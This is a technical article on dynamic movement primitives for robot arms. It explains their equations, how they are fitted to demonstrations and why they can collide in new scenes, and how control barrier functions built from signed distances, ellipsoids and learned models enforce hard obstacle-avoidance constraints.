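# Hard safety constraints for learned dynamic movement primitives: keeping a robot clear of obstacles in new surroundings

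## What a dynamic movement primitive is and what a hard constraint demands

A dynamic movement primitive (DMP, or "primitive" for short) is a small set of differential equations that stores and reproduces one robot motion. Engineers fit the equations to a motion that a person has shown the robot, often only once. The reproduced motion settles at whatever goal the engineer sets but takes no account of obstacles, so a robot that repeats it in a rearranged workspace can hit things that were not there during the demonstration. Avoiding them requires a hard constraint, which is a condition on the robot's position that must hold at every instant.

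Movement primitives belong to learning from demonstration, in which a person teaches a robot a skill by showing it instead of programming it. In one method, kinesthetic teaching, a person holds the robot's arm and guides it through the task while sensors record the motion. To teach the arm to move a cup across a table, the person might guide it to grip the cup, lift it 15 cm, carry it 40 cm to the right and set it down. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) illustrates the method with a similar pick-and-place lesson. Simply replaying the recording fails when the next cup is somewhere else. Replay also ties every position to a clock time, so any disturbance that delays the arm puts it out of step with the plan.

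### The equations

The equations below drive one coordinate of the end-effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. They follow *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration* (2009), in which Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues used them to teach a robot arm to place objects and pour water. A dot over a symbol means its rate of change over time.

τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + Kf(s)

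τẋ = v

τṡ = −αs

f(s) = s · Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ(s) / Σᵢ ψᵢ(s), with ψᵢ(s) = exp(−bᵢ(s − cᵢ)²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, v | position along one axis; velocity multiplied by τ |
| x₀, g | start position; goal position |
| K, D | stiffness of the spring; strength of the damping |
| τ | time scale of the motion (larger means slower) |
| s, α | phase, which falls from 1 towards 0; the constant that sets how fast it falls |
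| f(s) | forcing term, the learned part that gives the motion its shape |
| wᵢ | weights, the numbers that the fitting determines |
| ψᵢ, cᵢ, bᵢ | bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of the phase; their centres; constants that set their widths |

Without the two terms that contain s, the first equation describes a mass on a damped spring. The spring pulls x towards g in proportion to the distance between them, and the damper resists the motion. Engineers choose D = 2√K, which gives the characteristic polynomial τ²λ² + Dτλ + K a double root at −√K/τ. The system is then critically damped, so x settles at g as quickly as that spring allows without oscillating. With less damping, the gripper would move past the cup and come back.

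The phase s acts as a clock. It follows s = e^(−αt/τ), so with α = 4 it has dropped to about 0.018 when t reaches τ. Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic movement primitives in robotics*, describe a common variant in which the gap between the planned and measured positions slows the decay of s, so a robot that someone holds back resumes the motion where it left off.

What the terms in s contribute is easier to see after a rearrangement:

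τv̇ = K[x₀s + g(1 − s) + f(s) − x] − Dv

The spring now pulls towards a moving anchor instead of a fixed goal. The anchor slides from x₀ to g as the phase s decays, and f(s) displaces it to produce the lifts, bends and detours of the demonstration. The sliding part of the anchor starts at x₀, which prevents an initial jerk towards a distant goal.

Because f is multiplied by s, the displacement fades out and the anchor comes to rest at g. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013) use this in *Dynamical Movement Primitives* to prove convergence, treating the force as a bounded shift of the goal. A damped spring responds to a bounded input with bounded motion, and once the shift has decayed, only the spring and damper remain, so x converges to g. This holds for any finite weights, so neither a poor demonstration nor a later change to the weights can prevent convergence.

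For a motion in space, each coordinate has its own copy of the first two equations and its own weights. All copies share one phase, which keeps them synchronized. Pastor and colleagues used three copies for the position of the end-effector, four for its orientation and three for the fingers. The output is a plan, a stream of desired positions, velocities and accelerations. A separate controller has to turn the plan into joint movements.

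### Fitting the force to a demonstration

Fitting works backwards from the recorded motion to the force that would have caused it.

1. Record the position at regular instants and differentiate it to obtain velocity and acceleration. Pastor and colleagues recorded the end-effector at 480 Hz.
2. Take x₀ from the first sample and g from the last, and set τ from the duration. Recordings usually begin and end with a pause, so Ijspeert and colleagues suggest trimming them where the speed is below 2% of its maximum and multiplying the remaining duration by 1.05 to make up for the lost tails. Then compute s for every sample.
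3. Solve the first equation for the force: f_target = (τv̇ + Dv)/K − (g − x) + (g − x₀)s.
4. Choose the weights that bring f(s) as close as possible to f_target.

The last step is cheap because f is linear in its weights. The usual method, locally weighted regression, fits each weight separately, counting most heavily the samples near the centre of its Gaussian:

wᵢ = Σₜ ψᵢ s f_target / Σₜ ψᵢ s²

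The sums run over the recorded samples, and the fit needs no iterative search. Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019), in *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, instead find all the weights together by solving one linear system. They space the centres evenly in time, which crowds them towards s = 0, and set each width from the distance to the neighbouring centre. With 20 Gaussians, Ijspeert and colleagues reproduced almost exactly a curve that reverses direction on its way to the goal.

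One weakness, which Saveriano and colleagues point out, is that the exponential phase s is already very small well before the motion ends, so the regression needs relatively large weights to reproduce the last part. Other researchers have replaced the exponential phase with one that decreases linearly, or one that stays near 1 and drops late.

### New goals, new starts, new speeds

After fitting, the weights stay fixed and the engineer adapts the motion by changing g, x₀ and τ. If the goal moves by Δ, the new motion is the original plus a smooth drift that grows from zero to Δ. In the cup example, the start and the goal have the same height, so the lift comes entirely from f. The arm therefore still lifts the cup 15 cm if the new goal is 60 cm away instead of 40. Moving x₀ and g together by the same amount shifts the whole motion without changing its shape.

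Changing τ changes only the speed of the motion. Dividing time by τ removes τ from all three differential equations, so doubling τ makes the primitive follow the same path in twice the time.

An older but still common form of the equations leaves out the term K(g − x₀)s and multiplies the forcing term by (g − x₀). This makes the shape scale with the distance between start and goal, which can be useful. Ijspeert and colleagues trained a primitive to write a cursive "a" and then moved the end point far away. The primitive produced a large "a" with the scaling and something closer to a "u" without it.

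The older form fails badly for the cup. If start and goal are at the same height, the scaling factor is zero and the arm never lifts. If the demonstration ended 1 mm higher than it began, a new goal 1 cm above the start multiplies everything by ten and turns the 15 cm lift into a 1.5 m lift. A goal 1 mm below the start flips the sign and sends the gripper 15 cm down into the table. Pastor and colleagues moved to the newer form because their placing motions began and ended at about the same height. In the newer form, the shape no longer grows or shrinks with the distance, which Ginesi and colleagues count as an important drawback. They restore the scaling by using the fact that the equations keep their form when one rotates, stretches or shifts the whole motion.

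### From 2002 to the present

Preliminary work on primitives appeared in 2001, and the version that became popular followed a year later. In *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal taught a humanoid robot to make forehand and backhand tennis swings. A person wearing a suit that measured joint angles demonstrated each swing. Two cameras then located the ball, and the robot set new goals for its joints to match the ball's position. When the ball was not too far from the original target, the robot reached it with a swing very similar to the demonstration.

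That version added the learned force to the equation for position and took its phase from a second-order system. By 2013 the force had moved to the equation for acceleration, because the earlier placement was harder to analyse. The phase had also become the single decaying variable given above. The 2013 paper kept the (g − x₀) factor in its main equations and discussed alternatives. Gutierrez and colleagues trace the form without the factor to work by Park and colleagues in 2008.

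Their January 2026 survey covers more than 700 papers from nearly three decades and describes DMPs as "well understood and widely used". DMPs are now one of several families of movement primitives. Probabilistic movement primitives, for instance, learn a distribution over many demonstrations, while others build on neural networks. DMPs still appeal because they need only a single demonstration. Saveriano and colleagues call the DMP in effect the first method that newcomers to imitation learning try on their robots. The limits that Gutierrez and colleagues list include the reliance on Gaussian functions, the sensitivity to hand-set parameters and to the choice of goal, and the restriction to one demonstration.

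### Hard constraints and the safe set

Obstacle avoidance can be a soft or a hard constraint. A soft constraint adds a collision penalty to a minimized objective that also includes other terms, such as deviation from the demonstration. Suppose that cutting a depth p into an obstacle lowers the rest of the objective by cp and that the penalty is λp². The total, λp² − cp, is smallest at p = c/(2λ), which is greater than zero for every finite λ, so a heavier penalty makes the collision shallower but does not remove it. A hard constraint allows only motions with no penetration, even if they do worse on the other terms.

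Control theory states such a constraint through a function h of the robot's state. The safe set contains all states in which h is zero or more:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

For a gripper near a box, x now stands for the gripper's position in space, and h can be its distance from the box, with negative values inside the box. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call the set forward invariant if every motion that starts in it stays in it, and they define safety as this property. This definition is still standard, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses it.

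How could anyone verify that a motion will never leave the set, short of checking every future instant? Ames and colleagues credit the first answer to Nagumo in the 1940s: provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This is a correct test but an awkward rule for steering a robot, since it restricts nothing until the gripper touches the box. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere errs the other way, because the gripper could then never move closer to anything. The barrier condition lies between the two:

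ḣ ≥ −γh, with a constant γ > 0

A function h that satisfies it is a barrier function. The proof that h never becomes negative takes two lines:

d/dt (e^(γt)h) = e^(γt)(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0, so e^(γt)h(t) can never fall below its initial value h(0).

Hence h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which is zero or more whenever h(0) is.

The condition acts as a speed limit that tightens near the obstacle. With γ = 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm from the box may approach it at no more than 20 cm/s, and at 1 cm the limit is 2 cm/s. A gripper that starts 10 cm away must still be at least 1.35 cm away after one second. A larger γ permits a later and faster approach, while a smaller one makes the arm slow down further from the box and rules out some safe motions. If an error pushes the gripper slightly past the boundary, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, so a controller that satisfies the condition there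 moves the robot back towards the safe set. Ames and colleagues regard this as valuable on real machines, where noise and modelling errors are unavoidable.

Shaw, Jha and colleagues (2022) applied this inequality to primitives in *Constrained Dynamic Movement Primitives for Safe Learning of Motor Skills*. Since h depends on position, its rate of change is ḣ = ∇h · v/τ, where ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest and v now contains the velocities of all the axes. The condition therefore limits velocity, but the forcing term acts on acceleration, so any correction through the forcing term has to begin before the arm reaches its speed limit. Raising τ slows the approach but cannot make a path through the box safe, because h and the permitted approach speed are both zero at the surface, so even a slow collision violates the condition.

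Invariance on its own is also easy to achieve, because an arm that never moves satisfies it. Ames and colleagues use a distinction from computer science between safety properties, which require that bad things never happen, and liveness properties, which require that good things eventually happen. The convergence proof for primitives establishes liveness, and the barrier condition establishes safety. A robot that must deliver its cup without touching the box needs both, but no method can provide both if the goal lies outside the safe set.

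## Why a primitive that reaches its goal can still hit something

The convergence proof for primitives covers only the end of the motion. A gripper can break a hard constraint by knocking over a bottle and still converge to the goal g.

Because the forcing term always fades, one demonstration can serve for many goals. In *Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation*, Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues taught a robot arm a single placing movement, and it could then carry a cup between any two positions they gave it. When they put an obstacle in the arm's path and switched off the avoidance term they had added to the equations, the arm hit the obstacle.

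The proof does keep the motion within some bound, but the size of that bound depends on the weights and the spring, not on where the obstacles are, so the arm may still hit one.

### No obstacle in the equations

With a fixed spring, damper and phase, a primitive's path depends only on the start, the goal and the weights. The primitive therefore produces the same path in two scenes with the same start and goal, even if a box blocks that path in one of them.

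The regression receives only positions, velocities and accelerations, so fitting adds no information about the surroundings. If one person guides the arm in a curve around a vase and another guides it through the same curve over an empty table, both recordings give the same weights. If someone later moves the vase, the arm still curves around its old position. If the goal moves instead, the curve changes even though the vase has not moved.

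Shaw, Jha and colleagues showed such collisions on real robots in *Constrained Dynamic Movement Primitives for Collision Avoidance in Novel Environments*. They demonstrated a block-stacking motion in a workspace free of obstacles, then placed a box in the way, and the plain primitive drove the arm into it. The same thing happened when they taught a robot to move chess pieces and then added an obstacle on the board.

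### Over-scaling

Even in an unchanged scene, a new goal can send the arm somewhere the demonstration never went, as happened to the cup under the older form of the equations. The equation for acceleration in that form shows exactly how far:

τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv + (g − x₀)f(s)

Let y = (x − x₀)/(g − x₀) be the displacement from the start as a fraction of that distance, and let u = v/(g − x₀). Dividing the equations by (g − x₀) gives

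τu̇ = K(1 − y) − Du + f(s), τẏ = u

The start and goal no longer appear, so an arm that begins at rest traces the same curve y(t) every time. Its position is x(t) = x₀ + (g − x₀)y(t), so every displacement along the axis is proportional to (g − x₀).

If a demonstration ends 0.05 m above its start but rises to 0.15 m above it on the way, y peaks at 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. For a goal 0.20 m above the start, the peak height becomes 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 m, and the speeds and accelerations grow fourfold. For a goal 0.05 m below the start, the arm dips to 0.15 m below the start, perhaps into the table.

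In *Improved online DMP spatial generalization and incorporation of dynamic via-points*, Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri (2022) simulated a demonstration that began and ended close together, and had to shrink the resulting motion by a factor of 400 to fit it on the same plot as the demonstration. For demonstrations that end exactly where they began, Ijspeert and colleagues considered dividing by the distance between the demonstration's start and end plus a tiny constant, so that the forcing term never disappears in the fit. With a constant of 0.0001, a new goal 0.01 away from the start magnifies the forcing term by a factor of 100. They suggested scaling by the overall amplitude of the motion instead, so that the size of the shape doesn't depend on the position of the goal.

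Saveriano and colleagues list over-amplification among the "dangerous behaviors" of the older form, but it is still in use. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) relies on this form to transfer demonstrations to new scenes, and *DROM* (2026), a framework for language-guided robot manipulation, also multiplies the forcing term by the distance.

### Shifting or rotating the path instead

When the goal moves by Δ, the drift in the newer form follows a simple equation:

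x_new(t) = x_demo(t) + Δ·r(t), where τ²r̈ + Dτṙ + Kr = K(1 − s)

and r rises from 0 to 1 without overshooting. Moving the goal of the example from 0.05 m to 0.20 m makes Δ = 0.15 m, so the arm cannot rise above 0.30 m. With the goal 0.05 m below the start, the arm goes up first and then comes down to it, as in the demonstration.

This is far better behaved, but the drift can still push the arm into an obstacle that the demonstrated path would have cleared. Suppose the demonstrated path reaches its 15 cm peak halfway through the motion, directly over a box whose top is 7 cm above the start, and the new goal is 10 cm directly below the old one. Hoffmann and colleagues used K = 150 and a phase that falls to 0.001 by the end of the motion. With those settings, r is 0.86 at the halfway point, so the arm would be at 15 − 8.6 = 6.4 cm, which is 6 mm below the top of the box. With α = 4 (and τ equal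 to the duration), r is 0.71 and the arm passes 9 mm above the box.

Either setting can reproduce the original demonstration, so whether the robot hits the box here depends on a constant chosen without considering the box. Ginesi and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in simulation when they moved the goal further away. The newer form kept the demonstrated shape with α = 4 but lost it with α = 2.

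Their remedy rotates the whole path towards the new goal and stretches it along every axis by the ratio of the new start-to-goal distance to the demonstrated one. An arm shown lifting a cup 15 cm while carrying it 20 cm across a table will lift it 60 cm if the new place is 80 cm away, even though the table is no higher. Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri compared two variants of this approach on a pick-and-place motion and found that moving the goal further away horizontally magnified the height, speeds and accelerations.

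An earlier simulation from the same group limited heights to between 0.22 m and 0.50 m, speeds to 0.3 m/s per axis and accelerations to 0.4 m/s². A person demonstrated the motion by guiding a UR5e, an industrial arm, between two points fairly close together. The researchers then moved the target 0.7 m along each horizontal axis and 5 cm upwards. The standard primitive, in its scaled form, broke the position and speed limits. A rotating variant meant to curb over-scaling also broke them, and it stretched the vertical motion even more. The group's own method, a quadratic program that adjusts the weights, stayed within the limits.

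### Sudden changes of goal or duration

A primitive also accepts a new goal while the arm is moving, and this too leaves convergence intact. What suffers is the acceleration. In the newer form, a sudden goal change of Δ at phase s changes the acceleration at once by

K(1 − s)Δ/τ²

With K = 150, α = 4 and τ = 1 s, moving the goal by 10 cm 0.4 s into the motion adds 12 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity. The factor (1 − s) removes this jump when the goal changes at the start of the motion. In the older form, which lacks this factor, the spring alone adds 15 m/s² whenever the goal changes, and the rescaled forcing term also contributes. Small changes also matter. A camera tracking a moving target reports the target's position in steps, and in the same example a 5 mm step near the end of the motion adds 0.75 m/s².

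Ijspeert and colleagues smooth such changes with a filter, which lets g slide towards its new value instead of jumping:

τġ = α_g(g_new − g)

The filter makes the acceleration continuous but doesn't limit its size. A large α_g nearly reproduces the original jump, while a small one delays arrival at the goal, so an engineer has to tune α_g for each task, and even then the acceleration isn't guaranteed to stay within a limit.

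Changing the duration τ affects the speed first. When τ drops suddenly, the scaled velocity v stays the same, so the actual velocity v/τ jumps. Halving τ while the arm moves at 0.2 m/s doubles its speed to 0.4 m/s. Making that change within one 2 ms control cycle requires an acceleration of 100 m/s².

Lowering τ gradually removes the jump, but the rest of the motion must still run faster. Speeds increase in proportion to the speed-up, and accelerations increase with its square. In another simulation, the group shortened a seven-second motion to five seconds when two seconds had already passed, leaving three seconds for the remaining five seconds of motion. The unconstrained primitive produced large accelerations and exceeded even the outer limits the researchers had set.

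### Replaying the motion before the robot moves

The nominal motion is what the primitive produces without enforced constraints. It depends only on known numbers, so an engineer can compute it for the new scene before deciding whether the primitive needs correction.

1. Enter the new start, goal and duration, and integrate the equations without any avoidance.
2. At each time step, evaluate every constraint. For obstacles, use the signed distance to the nearest obstacle surface, which is negative inside the obstacle. For speed and acceleration, use the difference between the limit and the computed value.
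3. For each constraint, record the smallest value, where and when it occurs, and how long the value stays negative.

The smallest signed distance gives the depth of the worst collision, which a yes-or-no test does not. It also shows whether the time steps are short enough. The signed distance cannot change faster than the gripper moves. With a top speed V and steps of length δ, the gripper is never more than Vδ/2 from a sampled position, so it cannot touch anything between samples if every sampled distance exceeds Vδ/2. This margin is 0.25 mm at a top speed of 0.5 m/s with the 1 ms step that Ijspeert and colleagues use.

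The table gives the results of the test for the worked example, and negative numbers mean a collision. The tabletop lies 10 cm below the start, a shelf hangs 50 cm above it, and the top of the box is 7 cm above it at the halfway point. The demonstration never goes below its start. The rows for the newer form use the settings of Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Equations and goal height | Clearance above table (cm) | Clearance below shelf (cm) | Clearance above box (cm) |
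|---|---|---|---|
| Older form, +20 cm | 10 | −10 | 53 |
| Older form, −5 cm | −5 | 50 | −22 |
| Newer form, +20 cm | 10 | at least 20 | 21 |
| Newer form, −5 cm | 5 | at least 35 | −0.6 |

These failures need different fixes. Scaling causes both the table collision and the shelf collision, and switching to the newer form removes them without any obstacle avoidance. The failure in the last row requires a change of path. If the motion exceeds only the speed or acceleration limit in the replay, slowing it down is often enough.

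These figures treat the gripper as a point. A real gripper has width and may be holding something, so the test has to account for both. Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri ran a similar check while a UR5e packed cartons into boxes. In every 2 ms control cycle, they sampled 30 future points on the planned path and tested whether any lay inside a box around the obstacle, enlarged by half the carton's size. If one did, they added intermediate points that led the path around the obstacle.

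Their motion lasted ten seconds, so at the beginning the 30 points were about a third of a second apart. At 0.2 m/s, that is a gap of nearly 7 cm, wide enough for a single check to miss a thin post. The points shift along the path each cycle, so repeated checks are less likely to keep missing it. A replay before the motion can use much finer steps, but its result holds only for the scene, goal and duration used in the replay. If a person moves the box or the target after the arm has started, the engineer needs a new replay or a method that enforces the constraint during the motion.

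## Describing the obstacles as a safe set

Before checking or correcting a motion, an engineer has to turn the scene into the function h that defines the safe set. The resulting guarantee covers only what h describes. If the engineer leaves out a shelf, the arm can still hit it, even though the proof of invariance remains valid.

### Signed distance

The usual choice for h is the signed distance d(x) from a point x to the nearest obstacle surface, negative inside the obstacle. According to *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026), the gradient of d outside the obstacle is a unit vector pointing directly away from the nearest surface point. With h = d, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh therefore limits the actual speed of approach and leaves motion parallel to the surface unrestricted.

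Simple shapes have exact formulas, which the graphics programmer Inigo Quilez has collected:

- Sphere with centre c and radius r: d = ‖x − c‖ − r
- Box with centre c and half-lengths b: d = ‖max(q, 0)‖ + min(max(q₁, q₂, q₃), 0), where q = abs(x − c) − b
- Plane with unit normal n and offset a: d = n·x + a

In the box formula, each component of q measures how far the point lies beyond the faces on that axis, and it is negative between them. A box 20 cm wide, 20 cm deep and 14 cm high has b = (10, 10, 7). A point 13 cm to the side of the centre and 11 cm above it has q = (3, −10, 4), so d = √(3² + 4²) = 5 cm. A point 8 cm to the side and 3 cm above has q = (−2, −10, −4), so it is inside the box, 2 cm from the nearest face. A tilted box requires first rotating x into the box's own axes.

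Planes describe tables, walls and the edges of the workspace, with n pointing towards the permitted side. Shaw and colleagues recommend planes for workspace limits. They represented the new obstacles as boxes in their block-stacking and chess experiments.

### Adding the tool and its load

If a ball of radius r around x contains the gripper and whatever it holds, then requiring h(x) = d(x) − r ≥ 0 keeps the whole ball clear of obstacles.

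A single ball that covers a long object also covers a lot of empty space. A bottle 30 cm long with a radius of 4 cm, gripped at its middle, needs a ball of radius √(15² + 4²) = 15.5 cm. When the robot carries it upright past a wall, the bottle stays 11.5 cm further away than necessary. Five balls of radius 5 cm, spaced 6 cm apart along the bottle, also cover it and add only 1 cm at the sides. But their centres move when the gripper turns, so h depends on the gripper's orientation as well as its position.

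If the orientation is fixed, the engineer can enlarge the obstacle by the exact shape of the load instead. For a carton with half-lengths e, aligned with the box, this means replacing b with b + e and treating the carton as a point. The general form of this operation is the Minkowski sum. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such operations to compute the exact signed distance between flat-faced solids, including the depth of an overlap, and tests the method on models of mobile robots.

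### Combining several obstacles

With several obstacles, the true clearance is the smallest of the individual distances. This minimum has a kink wherever the two smallest distances are equal. Halfway between two posts, for example, a tiny movement from one side of the midpoint to the other reverses ∇h. The barrier condition contains ∇h, so the constraint jumps there. An optimiser that adjusts the motion needs derivatives of the constraint, and hence second derivatives of h, which do not exist at that point.

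Shaw and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth one:

smin(d₁, d₂) = min(d₁, d₂) − (k/6) · (max(k − |d₁ − d₂|, 0)/k)³

The blending radius k is a length. If the distances differ by k or more, the correction is zero, and if they are equal it reaches its largest value, k/6. The function therefore never overstates the clearance and understates it by at most k/6. Writing δ = d₁ − d₂ and expanding the cube for |δ| < k shows how the kink disappears:

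smin = (d₁ + d₂)/2 − k/6 − δ²/(2k) + |δ|³/(6k²)

The plain minimum equals (d₁ + d₂)/2 − |δ|/2, which has a kink at δ = 0. The correction adds |δ|/2, which cancels the kink, and the remaining |δ|³ term has continuous first and second derivatives.

Smoothing can make the optimiser treat a narrow open passage as closed. In the middle of a 4 cm gap, both distances are 2 cm, so smin is 2 − k/6, which reaches zero at k = 12 cm. On either side of the middle, smin is even lower. A gripper with a radius of 1.5 cm leaves only 0.5 cm on each side, so k = 3 cm is enough to close the gap. To keep a passage open, k must stay below six times the clearance on each side. However, a smaller k makes the bend in h sharper, which brings back some of the original difficulty for the optimiser.

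With more than two obstacles, one applies smin repeatedly, and the loss can exceed k/6. For three equal distances, the loss is about 0.26k. Quilez points out that the order of merging also matters. Merging 1,024 equal distances in pairs, then merging the results in pairs and so on, gives a loss of 1.67k, while merging them one at a time keeps the loss below k. The function is therefore a poor choice for the thousands of points in a camera image.

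Bartelt, Kaypak and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Signed Distance*, use a smooth minimum that preserves the sign. For positive distances it is

(d₁⁻ᵐ + d₂⁻ᵐ)^(−1/m)

With m = 3, the value in the middle of the 4 cm gap is 1.6 cm, and no choice of m closes the gap. A smooth distance between convex solids, built from this function, was tested on a Franka Emika Panda arm reaching into a corridor of three boxes. With the exact distance, nearly parallel faces made the nearest point jump from one side of a box to the other within 40 ms, and the joint commands chattered. The smooth distance removed the chatter, but it took up to about 5 ms per pair of shapes on one processor core, about 500 times longer than the exact calculation. It also falsely indicated contact in about 0.7% of random test poses.

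An engineer can also avoid taking the minimum by imposing a separate barrier condition for each obstacle. This removes the kink between obstacles without reducing clearance, but checking ten obstacles at 100 instants then requires 1,000 inequalities instead of 100.

### Ellipsoids, superquadrics and convex pieces

Household objects are rarely spheres or boxes. Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Movement Primitives*, describe an obstacle by a function C that is zero on its surface and grows with distance from it. They use C to shape a repulsive force, but it can also serve as h. For an ellipsoid with semi-axes ℓᵢ it is

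C(x) = Σᵢ ((xᵢ − cᵢ)/ℓᵢ)² − 1

This function is smooth everywhere, but its value is not a distance. With semi-axes of 5 cm and 20 cm, a point 5 cm from the surface has C = 3 beyond the end of the short axis and C = 0.56 beyond the end of the long one. The barrier proof still works because it uses only the zero surface and the gradient, but the speed limits change. With γ = 2 per second, the maximum approach speed under signed distance is 10 cm/s at both points, while under C it is 7.5 cm/s at the first point and 9 cm/s at the second.

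Enlarging an ellipsoid is riskier, because adding 4 cm to each semi-axis can leave less than 4 cm of clearance between the axes. For this ellipsoid, the clearance falls to about 3.4 cm in places. Pairet, Ardón and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalisable Coupling Terms for Obstacle Avoidance via Low-dimensional Geometric Descriptors*, avoid this problem by enlarging the measured obstacle points by the shape of the end-effector before fitting the ellipsoid. A best fit can still leave some points outside, so a hard constraint also requires a check that the ellipsoid encloses them all.

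Ellipsoids fit boxes loosely. The smallest one around the 14 cm box rises 5.1 cm above its lid. A superquadric replaces the squares in C with higher powers, which flattens the sides and sharpens the corners. With eighth powers, the excess above the lid falls to 1.0 cm. The higher powers also make C very steep far from the surface, which limits the approach speed. At twice the surface's distance from the centre along an axis, the barrier permits only a quarter of the speed that a signed-distance barrier would.

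A single convex shape can't accurately represent a hollow object such as an open bin, because it fills the hollow. If the robot has to place something in the bin, the goal lies outside the safe set. Ginesi and colleagues suggest using the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the object, only when neither the start nor the goal is in the hollow. Otherwise, they split the object into convex pieces. Five thin boxes can represent the bottom and walls of a bin. However, the distances to opposite walls are equal along the centre line, where a gripper is likely to descend, so the kink returns there.

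| Description | Value of h | Excess above the 14 cm box | Open bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | no unit, smooth | 5.1 cm | fills the hollow |
| Superquadric, eighth powers | no unit, steep far away | 1.0 cm | fills the hollow |
| Convex hull | signed distance | none | fills the hollow |
| Convex pieces with smooth minimum | never above the true distance | none for a single box | keeps the hollow but narrows it |

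### Speed, orientation and joint limits

The safe set can also limit velocity. For a speed limit V along one axis, h = V − ẋ gives the barrier condition ẍ ≤ γ(V − ẋ), so the permitted acceleration shrinks as the speed nears the limit. An acceleration limit is simpler, because the primitive's equation gives the acceleration directly.

A limit on braking can make a state unsafe even when the arm is still some distance from an obstacle. An arm that can brake at no more than 0.4 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop from 0.2 m/s, so it will hit a box that it approaches at that speed from 3 cm away. Requiring h = d − u²/(2A) ≥ 0 excludes such states, where d is the distance to the obstacle, u is the approach speed and A is the braking limit.

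Some tasks also restrict how the tool may tilt. Shen, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Execution of Learned Orientation Skills with Conic Control Barrier Functions*, keep a tool axis inside a cone around a reference direction:

h = cos(angle between the two axes) − cos θ

The angle θ is the largest permitted tilt. For a cup that must stay within 15° of vertical, h is 0.019 at a tilt of 10° and −0.026 at 20°. One cone leaves the cup free to spin about its own axis, but using three, one per axis, restricts its full orientation.

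Shen and colleagues learned θ from the spread of several demonstrations, so the cone narrows where people held the tool consistently. They taught a robot a cutting motion with five demonstrations, and six users then steered the blade remotely, sometimes deliberately trying to exceed the permitted tilt. The blade never exceeded the limit with the barrier on, but without it the blade exceeded the limit by an average of 2.2 times the permitted angle. The motion model was a learned dynamical system other than a DMP, but the barrier depends only on orientation. One weakness of learning θ this way is that people may hold the tool consistently out of habit as much as to avoid danger.

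If the primitive stores joint angles, joint limits have simple barriers, q_max − q and q − q_min for each joint angle q. With an end-effector primitive, a controller computes the joint angles afterwards, and a seven-joint arm can usually hold the same gripper pose with its elbow in many places. A function h of gripper position alone therefore cannot enforce joint limits or keep the elbow away from a shelf.

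Self-collision is harder because the distance between two links depends on all the joints between them, and the closest pair of links can change abruptly. Bartelt and colleagues applied their smooth distance to pairs of links in the corridor experiment. Another approach measures distance in joint space, as the smallest change in joint angles that would cause a collision. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) approximates this distance with a neural network, on the grounds that an exact formula is hard to derive.

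### Barriers taught by hand

A person can also show the robot where its limits are. Saveriano and Lee (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions for Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamical Systems*, had a user guide a KUKA arm along the edge of the permitted region. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Store the position ten times a second. In three dimensions, three points are enough to fit a plane.
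2. Choose the sign of the plane's normal so that the goal lies on the permitted side.
3. If a later point lies close to an existing plane, use it to refine that plane. If it lies well inside all of them, start a new one.
4. If the user pushes the arm well beyond a plane, delete that plane.

The planes make a simple safe set. In a two-dimensional test, the correction took 0.2 ms per step, compared with about 10 ms for a numerical optimiser. But three points taken in a fraction of a second lie close together. If they span only 2 cm, an error of 1 mm at one end can shift the plane by 2.5 cm half a metre away.

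Planes also enclose only convex regions, so they cannot cut out an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. Saveriano and Lee show that a plane placed beside the obstacle can fail in two ways. If it cuts off the goal, the motion stops at the plane. If it cuts off the start, the controller drives the robot towards the permitted side, possibly through the obstacle.

### Barriers from camera data

Depth cameras supply a point cloud, a set of measured points on visible surfaces. The distance to the nearest measured point can overstate the true clearance, because the nearest part of the surface may lie between points. If every part of the surface is within ρ of a measured point, subtracting ρ from that distance gives a value no greater than the true clearance. For points on a 1 cm grid, ρ is about 0.7 cm. No such correction works for surfaces the camera cannot see.

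*RNBF* (2025) trains a neural network on a series of depth images to learn the signed distance of the scene for robot navigation. *BR-MPPI* (2025) instead trains a network on the robot's own shape, which engineers know in advance, and penalises errors in distance and gradients whose length differs from 1. It then evaluates the network at the measured points, so a new obstacle requires new points but no new training.

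Long, Lee and colleagues (2025) extend this to the whole arm in *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control*. One network estimates how far the joints must turn before any part of the arm touches a given point, and another estimates how far they must turn before two links touch each other. The barrier h is the smallest of these values over all points in the point cloud. They tested the method on a six-joint xArm6 among moving obstacles, using only point-cloud observations.

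### What a guarantee means when h is learned

With a learned function ĥ, the barrier proof shows only that ĥ stays at zero or above. If ĥ differs from the true h by at most E throughout the workspace, enforcing ĥ ≥ E ensures that h ≥ 0. E must be at least the largest error anywhere in the workspace, so the average error at test points, which is usually what is reported after training, is not enough to set it.

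If ĥ changes at a rate of at most L, testing it on a grid gives a bound on its largest error. The true distance changes by at most 1 mm per millimetre, so the error can grow by at most (L + 1)ρ at a distance ρ from a grid point. With a 2 mm grid and L = 1.2, the bound is the largest error found on the grid plus 3.8 mm. A cubic metre of workspace needs about 125 million test points at this spacing.

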